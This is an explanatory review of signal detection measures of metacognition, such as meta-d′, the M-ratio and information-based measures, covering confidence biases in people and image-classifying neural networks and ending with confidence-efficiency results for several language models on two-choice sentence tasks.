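Suppose the observer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms gives high confidence to 50% of correct answers and 26% of wrong ones. An ideal observer with the same d′ that gave high confidence to 50% of correct answers would give it to only 13% of wrong ones. The table gives this ideal percentage of wrong answers for other values of d′, with the cut-offs always set so that half of the correct answers get high confidence.

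| d′ of the ideal observer | Wrong answers given high confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1.0 | 26% |
| 1.5 | 16% |
| 1.68 | 13% |

The observed 26% matches a d′ of 1.0, so meta-d′ is 1.0. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, here 1.0/1.68, or about 0.59. The observer chose between left and right with a d′ of 1.68, but rated confidence only as well as an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.0. Fleming and Lau call the ratio metacognitive efficiency and would describe this observer as losing about 41% of the evidence between the decision and the rating.

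Meta-d′ measures how well an observer's confidence ratings separate right from wrong answers, and the M-ratio divides meta-d′ by d′ to measure how well the ratings use the evidence available to the observer. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, compare two observers who both have a meta-d′ of 1, one with a d′ of 1 and the other with a d′ of 2. Their ratings separate right from wrong answers equally well, but the first observer's M-ratio is 1 and the second's is 0.5, because the first makes better use of poorer evidence. Meta-d′ is therefore the measure to use when deciding how far to rely on the ratings, while the M-ratio is usually more suitable for studying self-monitoring itself.

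Neither number shows why monitoring falls short. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials by an observer with a d′ of 2 whose evidence picked up extra noise between the choice and the confidence rating, and got a meta-d′ of 1.07. Confidence cut-offs that vary from trial to trial would also lower meta-d′, even if no evidence were lost. Maniscalco and Lau therefore call the measure "descriptive but not explanatory".

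### Fitting the model to real ratings

With real data the match is rarely exact, because a scale with several levels gives more points than one value of d′ can fit. Maniscalco and Lau use maximum likelihood. They search for the parameter values that make the observed ratings most probable. The parameters are meta-d′ and the confidence cut-offs. A four-point scale needs three cut-offs on each side. For each combination of stimulus, response and confidence level, the model predicts a probability P, and n is the number of trials observed. The search maximises the sum of n × log P over all combinations.

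Suppose the observer in the example completed 1,000 trials and gave high confidence to 400 of 800 correct answers and 52 of 200 wrong ones. These counts are about 9,000 times as probable with a meta-d′ of 1.0 as with a meta-d′ of 1.68, even using the confidence cut-offs that best fit the counts at 1.68.

The fit keeps the ratio c/d′ at its observed value because the same c reflects a stronger preference for one answer when d′ is lower. A criterion of 1 is a moderate preference when d′ is 3, but when d′ is 1 it lies beyond the centre of the right-hand curve. The procedure also draws separate type 2 ROC curves for "left" and "right" answers and finds the single meta-d′ that best fits both. With one combined curve, an observer could score worse just for being more willing to express confidence in one answer than the other. For example, with d′ at 2 and cut-offs at −1 and 1, the type 2 hit rate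 is 59% and the false alarm rate is 14%. With cut-offs at −1.5 and 0.76, the false alarm rate is still 14% but the hit rate drops to 54%, although the evidence is the same.

Maximum likelihood works badly with few trials, which are common in patient and brain-imaging studies. It gives a single estimate for each person, and the usual group comparison treats an estimate from 50 trials as if it were as certain as one from 500. Some combinations of answer and confidence may also never occur, such as high confidence in a wrong answer. Researchers usually handle these zero counts by adding a small number to every count, which can bias the estimate.

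*HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) offers a hierarchical Bayesian method that estimates each participant's M-ratio together with the group average. It assumes that the logarithms of individual M-ratios form a bell curve around the group's value (on a log scale, halving and doubling count equally). It starts from a broad range of plausible values, which Fleming checked against 167 earlier estimates, and narrows the range as the data come in. Estimates for people with few or erratic ratings move towards the group average, while those for people with plentiful data stay roughly the same. Sparse or erratic data are less of a problem with machines. Servajean and Servajean, for example, ran at least ten thousand trials per task on each language model.

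### What the model takes for granted

Meta-d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, because d′ is the distance between two curves, one for each alternative. An open-ended trivia question has no second curve. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper applied the M-ratio to such questions by treating whether the answer was correct as the stimulus. The calculation then derives d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness, so the ratio stays close to 1 however good the monitoring is. Cacioli has since dropped the measure for open-ended questions. Servajean and Servajean gave their models two-way tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

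The two curves may also not have equal spread. Barrett and colleagues point out that equal spread is a safer assumption when the observer chooses between two stimuli than when the observer reports whether a stimulus is present. Maniscalco and Lau generated data from a model with unequal spreads and equally good monitoring of both answers. A model with equal spreads and better monitoring of one answer fitted the data well, and the reverse also held. So if people seem to monitor their "present" answers better than their "absent" ones, the reason may be that the evidence for present stimuli is more variable.

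The model also treats every trial as equally hard. When difficulty varies, confidence can follow it, which raises the M-ratio. Suppose half the trials are easy (d′ = 3) and half are hard (d′ = 1). An ideal observer can tell which is which, and gives high confidence whenever the chance of being right exceeds 88%. Pooling the trials gives a d′ of about 1.77, a type 2 hit rate of 53% and a false alarm rate of 6%. An ideal observer facing trials of a single difficulty would need a d′ of about 2.4 to produce those rates, so the M-ratio is about 1.4. Opt-out tests in animals have the same problem, and normalising by d′ does not solve it, because a surface cue to difficulty raises the M-ratio just as private evidence would.

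### How the M-ratio performs in practice

Researchers adopted the M-ratio largely because they expected it to be independent of performance. Guggenmos tested this on the Confidence Database, a shared collection of experiments, with 6,912 participants in the analysis. The M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each unit of d′. In a simulation in which noise affected only the confidence reports, it fell towards zero as performance approached chance. Fleming's hierarchical estimates depended on d′ more strongly, falling by 0.19 per unit. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing by it made the dependence much stronger, and Guggenmos advises against using the difference at all.

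The ratio is also erratic when d′ is small. If d′ is 0.2, an error of 0.2 in meta-d′ shifts the ratio by 1. Even among participants with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, 2.4% had negative M-ratios and 4% had values above 1.5. Guggenmos recommends at least 400 trials and a task that people get right about 80% of the time.

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on six large human datasets. To check that the measures respond to the quality of monitoring, Rahnev made some confidence ratings less accurate, lowering them by a point on correct answers and raising them by a point on wrong ones. Altering only 2% of trials this way lowered the average meta-d′ in one experiment from 1.14 to 0.98, and all 17 measures fell.

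They differed much more in what else affected them. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the means of two conditions, measured in standard deviations. Values around 0.2 count as small and values above 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
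| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |

Dividing by d′ thus removes most of the dependence on performance and slightly overcorrects. The second column is less expected, since Fleming and Lau, like Guggenmos, describe the type 2 AUROC as unaffected by a general tendency towards high or low ratings. That is true in theory, but in Rahnev's data people whose ratings had been shifted upwards scored higher on it. Rahnev created the shift artificially by recoding the original ratings, but applied the same test to every measure.

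The M-ratio is a rather poor measure of individuals. Estimates from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials agreed well once there were 100 trials, but estimates from different days did not. With 400 trials a day, the day-to-day reliability was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Rahnev treats values under 0.5 as poor. These day-to-day figures come from a single experiment. Unstable scores make it hard to show that someone who monitors well on one task also does so on another, but they are less of a problem when the same subjects take part in every condition.

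Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default because no alternative did clearly better on all the tests, but suggests adding a second measure that is biased in the opposite direction. One candidate is meta-noise, which estimates how much the confidence cut-offs vary and falls when overall confidence rises.

### Ratios above 1

If confidence drew only on the evidence behind the choice, the M-ratio could exceed 1 only through estimation error or the mixing of trials of different difficulty. It can also exceed 1 when more evidence arrives after the choice, as in Fleming and Daw's post-decisional model. Barrett and colleagues analysed an observer whose evidence grew between the answer and the confidence rating, and found that meta-d′ exceeded d′ wherever they put the cut-offs.

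In *Metacognitive Information Theory*, Dayan (2023) simulated an "actor" that made the choice with a d′ of 1 and a "rater" that judged it. The rater received a blurred copy of the actor's evidence and a separate signal of its own. The M-ratio was 1.7 when that signal was noisy and 4.5 when it was much cleaner. The actor's d′ is not a sensible baseline for a rater that has more information than the actor, so a ratio of 4.5 does not mean that the rater used 450% of the evidence.

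Rahnev warns against inferring a gain in evidence from a meta-d′/d′ ratio above 1, or a loss from a ratio below 1, because mixing easy and hard trials can raise the ratio above 1 and unstable cut-offs can lower it below 1. This matters for error monitoring, where a ratio above 1 looks like a sign that the subject has caught its own mistakes.

### Measuring confidence in bits

Dayan proposes an alternative that needs no bell curves and no two-way choice. It asks how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, and measures uncertainty as entropy. If a proportion p of answers is correct, the entropy in bits is

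H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of correctness is 1 bit when half the answers are right and 0 when all are right or all are wrong. The information in the ratings, which Dayan calls meta-I, is this entropy minus the average entropy that remains once the rating is known. Meta-I is the mutual information between confidence and correctness. Dividing it by the entropy of correctness gives meta-I₂ᵣ, the fraction of the uncertainty about correctness that the ratings remove.

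The observer in the worked example gets 80% of answers right, so the entropy of whether an answer is right is 0.72 bits. High-confidence answers make up 45% of answers and are right 88% of the time, which leaves 0.51 bits of uncertainty. Low-confidence answers are right 73% of the time, which leaves 0.84 bits. The weighted average is 0.694 bits, so the ratings reduce the uncertainty by 0.028 bits, or about 4%.

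Even the ideal observer with cut-offs at ±1 would remove only 10%, because evidence weak enough to cause an error on one trial in five reveals little about which trials those are. The example observer thus supplies about 38% as much information as the ideal one. This is lower than the M-ratio of 0.59 because information shrinks roughly with the square of d′ when evidence is weak.

The measure also works for open-ended questions, where d′ is undefined. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, which tests Dayan's measures on people matching faces, notes that the confidence levels need not have an order. A subject that said "maybe" for its right answers and "certainly" for its wrong ones would get a perfect score, because its confidence levels would still separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Calibration therefore has to be checked separately.

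Dividing by entropy still leaves the measure dependent on performance. In Dayan's calculations, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 removes about 0.052 of 0.89 bits of uncertainty, or 6%, and the share grows as d′ increases. Dayan also offers a version that divides by the information an ideal observer with the same d′ would supply. It behaves much like the M-ratio for ordinary human data, but it again assumes a two-way choice and bell curves. In the simulation with the well-informed rater it reached 12, whereas meta-I₂ᵣ was 0.7 and could still be read as a share of the uncertainty.

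The amount of information also depends on the rating scale. Dayan regards this as an advantage, because a rater who can tell an 82% chance of being right from an 88% chance deserves more credit than one who lumps them together. But researchers can compare two systems only if they sort both systems' confidence into the same number of levels. With few trials, chance differences between levels also inflate the estimate. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times, which removes any real connection between the two, and subtracting the information that still appears.

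## Do networks trained on images misjudge their confidence as people do?

Signal detection measures apply to anything that makes choices and rates its confidence in them, so researchers can run the same experiments on artificial neural networks as on people. Axel Cleeremans and his group in Brussels were early to try this. In *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) started from higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious because the person is aware of being in it, and asked what mechanism could produce that awareness. In their models, a second network learns to bet on the decisions of a first. Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, used such networks to model post-decision wagering, which Persaud and colleagues had proposed as a measure of awareness.

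More recent work tests whether networks that take images as input make the same mistakes about their own accuracy as people do. Most of it concerns people's tendency to become more confident when a stimulus gets stronger, even if they are no more likely to be right.

### The positive evidence bias

Mazor, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2023), in *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination*, give the example of someone deciding that there are more ants in the kitchen than in the living room. Each ant in the kitchen should raise that person's confidence as much as each ant in the living room lowers it, and the total number of ants should make no difference.

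In perception, the overall strength of the stimuli does affect confidence. Mazor and colleagues describe an experiment by Zylberberg and colleagues in which people judged which of two flickering stimuli was brighter on average. They were more confident when both stimuli were brighter. This is odd because the senses tend to be noisier for stronger stimuli, which should make people less sure.

Psychologists call the evidence for the chosen option positive evidence and the evidence for the other option negative evidence. The positive evidence bias is the tendency of confidence to rise with positive evidence and to underweight negative evidence. It amounts to the same thing as an effect of the total. If P is the positive evidence, N the negative evidence, and confidence depends on the difference with weight a and on the total with weight b, then

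a(P − N) + b(P + N) = (a + b)P − (a − b)N.

Whenever b is above zero, P counts for more than N.

To show the bias, experimenters keep accuracy constant by making the stimulus easier in one respect and harder in another. Koizumi and colleagues showed people two overlaid striped patterns, asked which had the higher contrast, and raised the contrast of both. Herce Castañón and colleagues asked people for the average tilt of eight striped patches. They raised the contrast of the patches, which makes the task easier, and the variability of the tilts, which makes it harder. In both studies, people were more confident about the higher-contrast stimuli, though their accuracy was the same. Animals show the bias too, opting out less often when the stimuli are stronger.

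The usual explanation is that people weigh the evidence for both options when they choose, but base their confidence mainly on the evidence for the option they chose. Suppose the evidence is 3 for one option and 2 for the other on one trial, and 6 and 5 on the next. The difference is 1 both times, so the choices are equally likely to be correct, but someone judging confidence this way would feel that the second choice is twice as well supported.

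In 2016, Maniscalco and colleagues derived a stranger prediction from the heuristic and confirmed it in people. The observer discriminates between two stimuli, s1 and s2, while the contrast of s1 stays fixed and the contrast of s2 varies. As the contrast of s2 increases, the task gets easier, so d′ rises. Meta-d′ also rises for "s2" answers but falls for "s1" answers, so confidence in "s1" answers predicts accuracy less well even though overall accuracy improves.

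A small calculation shows why. Suppose the evidence for each stimulus averages 0 when that stimulus is absent, the evidence for s1 averages 1.5 when s1 is present, and all evidence has a standard deviation of 1. The evidence for s1 then averages 1.7 on correct "s1" answers. An observer who sees s2 wrongly answers "s1" only when random evidence for s1 exceeds the evidence for s2, so the stronger s2 is, the more evidence for s1 a wrong answer requires. On these wrong answers, the evidence for s1 averages 0.9 if the mean evidence for s2 is 1, 1.3 if it is 2, and 1.75 if it is 3. In the last case, an observer who rates confidence by the evidence for s1 alone can no longer tell the wrong answers from the right ones. An observer who uses the difference between the evidence for s1 and for s2 still can, and should have a meta-d′ equal to d′.

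### Networks that learn to predict their own accuracy

*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the bias appears in networks trained to make their confidence as accurate as possible. In these convolutional networks, early layers scan the image with small filters and later layers combine the results. The last shared layer feeds two outputs. One names the object in the image, and the other gives the probability that this name is correct. During training, the target for that probability is 1 if the name was right and 0 if it was wrong. Nothing in the training rewards a preference for positive evidence.

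The researchers used two standard sets of images, handwritten digits and small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They randomly varied the contrast and visual noise of the images during training. For a third task, in which networks judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right, they replaced the confidence output with an option to decline, as in the animal experiments. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earned nothing. Declining earned a guaranteed reward that started at 0.5 and followed the network's recent accuracy up to a maximum of 0.75. This kept the network from learning to decline everything early in training, when it could hardly do the task.

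Webb and colleagues trained 100 networks in each setting and tested them on pairs of conditions with matched accuracy, about 55% with ten possible answers and about 75% with two. Confidence was higher when contrast and noise were both high than when both were low. Networks that could decline did so less often in the high condition. The bias also appeared when networks had to name the higher-contrast digit of two superimposed ones. Networks that learned to tell two digits apart, such as 3 and 9, reproduced the crossover that Maniscalco and colleagues had found in people, with meta-d′ falling as d′ rose on "s1" trials. The researchers had added noise to the confidence output for this test, but the pattern also appeared without it.

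So a network trained only for accurate confidence can show both signatures of the heuristic, but it could still have learned the heuristic as a shortcut. To check, Webb and colleagues used another network to compress each training image into two numbers, then plotted how the images of each digit were distributed. The standard model assumes round clouds of equal spread. These clouds were ellipses, with a variance about 2.4 times as large along the long axis as along the short one, and the long axes of two digits met at an angle of about 51 degrees. For clouds of this shape, the difference between the evidence for each digit is not the best guide to the probability of being right. An ideal observer that knew the true distribution showed the crossover and both versions of the bias.

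The ideal observer also predicted the networks' confidence slightly better than the heuristic did. Over a grid of test images with different contrasts for the two digits, the ideal observer explained 89% of the variance in confidence. The heuristic, which uses only the evidence for the chosen digit, explained 82%, and the difference in evidence between the two digits explained 42%. The networks differed enough from each other that no model could have explained much more than 90%. The heuristic is evidently still a good approximation to what the networks do.

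The bias changes with the training images, which is a better reason to prefer the ideal observer. The table shows the results for networks tested on the same matched conditions after four kinds of training.

| What varied during training | Confidence in the high condition compared with the low one |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise | Higher by 0.05 |
| Contrast only | Higher by 0.27 |
| Noise only | Lower |
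| Both, in a fixed ratio | No difference |

If only noise varies, noisier images are harder, so the best policy is to be less confident in the condition with more noise. If only contrast varies, images with higher contrast are easier. For each kind of test, the networks with the highest meta-d′ were generally those trained on images of that kind. The bias thus comes from relying on a cue that worked in training but misleads in an experiment designed to break the link between signal strength and accuracy.

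Human vision may not have had the same sort of training. Webb and colleagues chose the ranges themselves, and for the digits they varied contrast tenfold but noise only twofold. Their argument holds only if everyday scenes vary in a similar way, and the fixed-contrast result shows how much it depends on this.

The networks learned what Fleming and Daw call a first-order model, even though they had separate outputs for choice and confidence. In those that told two digits apart, two dimensions accounted for over 97% of the variation in activity in the last shared layer. The first gave the choice, and the second, which gave the confidence, was close to the absolute value of the first. A separate confidence output is therefore not enough to produce a second-order system, in which one process judges another.

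### Evidence that spreads out

Webb's networks had learned to rate their confidence, whereas Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, studied networks that had learned only to classify. Each of these networks ended in a single unit with an output between 0 and 1. An output above 0.5 meant "clockwise", and one below 0.5 meant "counterclockwise". Confidence was the probability that the output gave to the chosen answer. Such a network cannot disregard the evidence against its choice, because a single number represents the evidence for both options.

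They used a small four-layer network and two much deeper ones, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, which had already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They adapted two tasks from experiments by Koizumi and by Herce Castañón. The third task was new and used a single striped patch with varying contrast and noise. For each task, they trained 25 instances of each architecture on 10,000 images. For each architecture, they searched for three levels of stimulus strength at which accuracy stayed near 70%.

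Confidence rose with stimulus strength in all three architectures and all three tasks. The networks were also far too confident overall, with average confidence mostly above 0.9. To correct this, Shekhar and Rahnev divided the raw output by a constant before turning it into a probability. This lowered the small network's average confidence from 0.97 to 0.74, and confidence still rose with stimulus strength.

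They could also see where the effect came from by reading the output unit's activity. When contrast and noise both rose, the average activity for the two kinds of stimulus moved further apart, which makes the task easier, but the activity for each kind also became more variable, which makes it harder. Accuracy therefore stayed the same, but more trials ended up far from the middle, where confidence is high.

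Suppose the evidence averages 0.5 for one stimulus and −0.5 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and an observer reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than 1 away from zero. The observer gets 69% of answers right and is highly confident on 38% of trials. If the averages and the standard deviation both double, accuracy is still 69%, but the observer is highly confident on 66% of trials. An observer who knew the scale had changed would move the cut-offs outwards, which would remove the increase in confidence.

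Shekhar and Rahnev varied contrast and noise separately and found that contrast mainly affected the separation, while noise mainly affected the spread. The crossover between d′ and meta-d′ was less reliable. Each architecture produced it in two of the three tasks, and the task where it was missing depended on the architecture. They have no explanation for this inconsistency, which suggests that the crossover depends on details of the stimulus and network that have little to do with confidence.

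Their account describes what happens to the evidence but doesn't explain why, so it is compatible with Webb's, which concerns how an observer with a certain history should interpret evidence of this kind.

### Considering options that are not on offer

Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, derive the bias without using a neural network or assuming unequal spreads. An experimenter may offer two answers, but the person looking at the stimulus may consider others. For example, someone deciding whether a smudged digit is a 4 or a 6 may notice that it looks a bit like a 9.

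In their model the observer considers k possible stimuli, all equally likely beforehand, and receives evidence x for each. Confidence is the probability of the chosen stimulus a, calculated by Bayes' rule:

confidence = exp(μxₐ) / [exp(μx₁) + exp(μx₂) + … + exp(μxₖ)],

where μ is the observer's sensitivity. With two options, only the difference between them matters. If μ is 1 and the evidence is 2 for the chosen option and 1 for the other, confidence is 73%. If the evidence is 4 and 3, it is still 73%. Now add eight more options with evidence 0. Confidence is 41% in the first case and 66% in the second, although the gap between the two leading options has not changed.

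The extra options act as a fixed threshold that the chosen one has to clear. More evidence for the chosen option takes probability from every rival at once, while more evidence for one rival raises only that rival. Kozyra and colleagues calculated the ratio of the two effects. For a chosen option a and a particular unchosen option i, confidence is more sensitive to a than to i by a factor of

1 + Σ exp[μ(xⱼ − xᵢ)],

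where the sum runs over all the other options j. With two options there are no others and the factor is 1, so there is no bias. In the first ten-option example above it is 3.9. It grows with every option that the observer adds, whatever the evidence is.

This confidence is rational only for someone who has not ruled out the extra options. A person who fully accepted that the digit must be a 4 or a 6 should report 73% in both cases. The extra options do not affect the choice between 4 and 6, but they make confidence worse at separating right from wrong answers. This lowers the M-ratio even if no evidence is lost between the choice and the rating.

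Kozyra and colleagues then retrained Webb's networks on between two and ten different digits. The bias grew with the number of digits, quickly at first and then levelling off, as the formula predicts. They held accuracy at 55% throughout, which is close to chance with two digits and far above it with ten, so the conditions differed in how far accuracy exceeded chance as well as in the number of options. They report that the effect also appeared at other levels of training accuracy.

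The number of options cannot be the only cause of the bias in networks. Webb's tilted-patch networks were trained on only two kinds of stimulus, and the formula predicts no bias for them, yet they still declined less often when contrast and noise were high. The range of contrasts in training must have caused their bias.

### Telling the explanations apart

All of these accounts predict higher confidence for stronger stimuli at equal accuracy, so more tests of that prediction will not distinguish between them. The accounts differ in what should change the bias.

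If the bias comes from past experience, new experience should change it. Webb and colleagues point out that Maniscalco's group largely eliminated the crossover in people by giving them feedback on their confidence ratings. This is weak evidence, because people could also learn from feedback to give up a heuristic. A better test would train people on stimuli with constant contrast and varying noise. Such training reversed the bias in Webb's networks, which became less confident in the stronger condition. People who gave up a heuristic would lose the bias but should not reverse it.

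A second test changes the question but keeps the stimuli the same. Sepulveda and colleagues found that when people had to pick the lower-valued item of a pair, the bias reversed immediately, without any retraining, so that low value counted for more. Kozyra and colleagues argue that Webb's networks could not do this, because their bias is fixed by the images they were trained on. The finding is also hard to explain if strong input simply looks more convincing. It is easier to explain with a model in which the observer's current goal defines the options.

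As a third test, Kozyra and colleagues suggest leading people to expect a richer set of stimuli than they will see. If their account is right, the bias should become stronger even though the stimuli are the same. None of the other accounts would explain that change.

The spread of the evidence is the decisive measurement for testing Shekhar and Rahnev's account. The account would be wrong if people's confidence rose when the separation and spread of their internal evidence had not risen. Researchers can measure these quantities directly at a network's output unit, but in people they have to use a model to infer them from behaviour or noisy recordings.

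Mazor and colleagues add that the bias may also come from how people gather evidence. They simulated observers who received twelve noisy samples from each of two channels, knew exactly how noisy the samples were, and reported the true probability of being right. A basic version of this observer had no bias. The bias appeared if noise grew with the strength of the signal, as it does in the firing of nerve cells, or if the observer paid more attention to whichever channel seemed more likely to hold the signal. In both cases, it arose without a heuristic for confidence or experience with particular images.

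### Sampling evidence over time

Unlike people, ordinary image networks give the same answer every time they are given an image, and they take as long over an easy image as over a hard one. *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) describes a network without these limitations. The strengths of RTNet's connections are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. At each step, the program draws a new set of strengths and runs the image through the network, which gives slightly different evidence every time. It adds up the evidence for each possible answer and chooses the first answer whose total reaches a threshold. The number of steps stands for the response time.

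The researchers compared RTNet with 60 people who identified handwritten digits from 1 to 8. Each digit appeared for 300 milliseconds under visual noise, and participants then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Half the images were easy and half were hard, and participants had to favour speed in some blocks and accuracy in others. They saw each of 480 images twice. The researchers trained 60 instances each of RTNet and three rival networks that can also vary their processing time, then adjusted the noise and the thresholds until the networks matched the people's average accuracy.

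RTNet reproduced six patterns that the researchers considered basic to human decisions, including slower responses on errors and a long tail of slow responses. Only one of the patterns involved confidence, namely that correct answers get higher ratings than errors, and all four networks showed it. In a harder test, Rafiei and colleagues correlated each person's confidence in each image with the average confidence of the RTNet instances, using the agreement between that person and the other 59 as a ceiling. RTNet reached about 65% of the ceiling for confidence, and its three rivals reached 41% to 54%. Part of that lead came from differences between the four conditions. Within any one condition, RTNet predicted confidence no better than two of the rivals.

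RTNet is also more consistent than people. When shown the same image twice, people gave different answers 36% of the time and RTNet did so 20% of the time.

Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, used the same data to study how people turn evidence into confidence when there are eight possible answers. They applied seven rules for computing confidence to the evidence RTNet had accumulated when it made its decision. For each rule and each person, they fitted three cut-offs to convert the result into a rating from 1 to 4. The table shows how far each rule trailed the best one on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard measure of fit, averaged over participants. A gap of 10 points makes the better rule about 150 times as likely.

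| Confidence is computed from | AIC points behind the best |
|---|---|
| Difference in evidence between the top two options | 0 |
| Probability of the top option minus the average of the rest | 11.6 |
| Difference in probability between the top two options | 15.7 |
| Entropy of the probabilities of all eight options | 22.4 |
| Evidence for the chosen option only | 58.7 |
| Softmax, which scales the evidence by that for all options | 69.8 |
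| Probability of the chosen option | 80.6 |

The eight-option version of the balance of evidence did best. Using only positive evidence did much worse, which counts against that heuristic as a general account of confidence. The results are also a problem for Kozyra's explanation, in which confidence is the probability of the chosen option given all the others. The rule based on that probability came last, and softmax, the formula Kozyra and colleagues use to compute it, came second to last. However, the experiment did not vary stimulus strength at matched accuracy, so it tested how people rate confidence in general, not the bias itself.

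The top rules also performed more similarly than a ranking suggests. The first three did about equally well at predicting the effect of difficulty and the pattern in which confidence rises on correct trials, and falls on errors, as the task gets easier. The rule based on the difference in evidence did best at predicting which digits people would be more or less sure of. All seven rules predicted that people would be more confident when they favoured accuracy over speed, but the participants were not. Shekhar and colleagues attribute this mismatch to their experiment, because the instructions changed accuracy by only two or three percentage points and earlier studies did find the predicted increase in confidence.

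These results depend on RTNet's evidence resembling the evidence people use. The researchers fitted the network's noise and thresholds to the group average, and only the three cut-offs to individuals. If the network and people confuse different digits, the fit could favour the wrong rule. However, Shekhar and colleagues cite a separate study by Xue and colleagues in which the same rule performed best on tasks with three or five colours of dots, so the result is less likely to be specific to the digits.

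### What a match with people shows about mechanism

Researchers had taken higher confidence at matched accuracy, and the crossover between d′ and meta-d′, as signs that people ignore the evidence against their choice. Shekhar and Rahnev use their networks mainly to argue that ignoring this evidence is not necessary to produce either effect. A network that cannot ignore it produced both, so neither effect proves that people do. People might still ignore it, because several mechanisms can lead to the same ratings, and a match shows only that the network's mechanism is one of them.

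Recording from inside a system doesn't always show how it computes confidence. Webb and colleagues found this when they repeated a well-known brain study on their networks. In the original study, Peters and colleagues recorded electrical activity across the cortex while people judged whether an image showed a face or a house, and trained a program to estimate the evidence for each from the recordings. The difference between the two best predicted people's choices, but the evidence for the chosen option alone predicted their confidence about as well as the difference did, as if the brain ignored the evidence for the other option. Webb and colleagues got the same result when they analysed the activity of all layers of their network together. However, the network's last shared layer used one variable for both choice and confidence, and when they analysed that layer alone, the apparent difference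 between how the two were computed disappeared. A researcher who had only the recordings from the whole network would have wrongly concluded that choice and confidence relied on separate mechanisms.

Damaging the network allows a more demanding comparison because it tests parts of the system separately. When Webb and colleagues cut the activity in a trained network's first layer to 1%, the network still classified images well above chance, but its confidence was low and its meta-d′ was about zero, which resembles blindsight. Lak and colleagues showed that inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex in rats impairs confidence but not choices, but damage to the network's last shared layer never impaired confidence alone. The units for choice and confidence are mixed together in that layer, and nothing in training separates them.

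Networks can also fail to match people on a closely related task. Shekhar and Rahnev tested their networks on a task from Boldt and colleagues, in which people judge whether eight coloured patches are on average more red or more blue. When the colours are stronger and more varied but accuracy stays the same, people become less confident, whereas the networks became more confident, as they had with the striped patches. One suggested explanation is that people discount patches whose colour is far from the rest. Shekhar and Rahnev caution that the mismatch does not prove this, since networks and people may process colour differently.

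Mazor and colleagues found a similar limit with their simulated observers. Two of these had the human bias when choosing between stimuli. When the task was to detect whether any signal was present, all their models predicted that evidence in either channel would make an observer more inclined to say yes. But in four experiments, people were more confident that a bright stimulus was present when the other stimulus was unusually dark, although darkness anywhere is evidence against a signal. Across people, the size of this bias was unrelated to the size of the first.

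## What do these measures find in language models?

Researchers can test a language model with the same procedure they use on human volunteers, using sentences instead of dots or striped patches. Servajean and Servajean did this with OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. They used two-choice tasks, which meta-d′ requires, and ran enough trials for even an accurate model to make hundreds of mistakes.

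### Efficiency on two-choice tasks

In each trial the model saw one sentence in a new conversation, chose between two answers, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. In the sentiment task it judged whether the sentence was positive or negative, and in the source task whether it came from speech or writing. For the missing-word task, the researchers deleted a "the" from about half of the sentences, and the model said whether one was missing. Each model completed 10,000 trials of the source and missing-word tasks and 20,000 of the sentiment task, where d′ was above 3 and errors were rare.

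| Model | Task | d′ | M-ratio | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Source | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Missing word | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | Source | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek | Missing word | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | Sentiment | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral | Source | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
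| Mistral | Missing word | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1, so the models' confidence ratings were less informative than those of an ideal observer with the same d′. On the source task, for example, DeepSeek had a d′ of 2.52, but its ratings were only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.65. GPT-5 and DeepSeek were about equally efficient on every task, whereas Mistral matched GPT-5 on sentiment and was less efficient on the other two. A model's efficiency on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its efficiency on another.

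The type 2 AUROC follows d′ much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.9 across the nine combinations. GPT-5's AUROC dropped from 0.87 on sentiment to 0.73 on source because the source task was harder for it, although its efficiency was the same on both.

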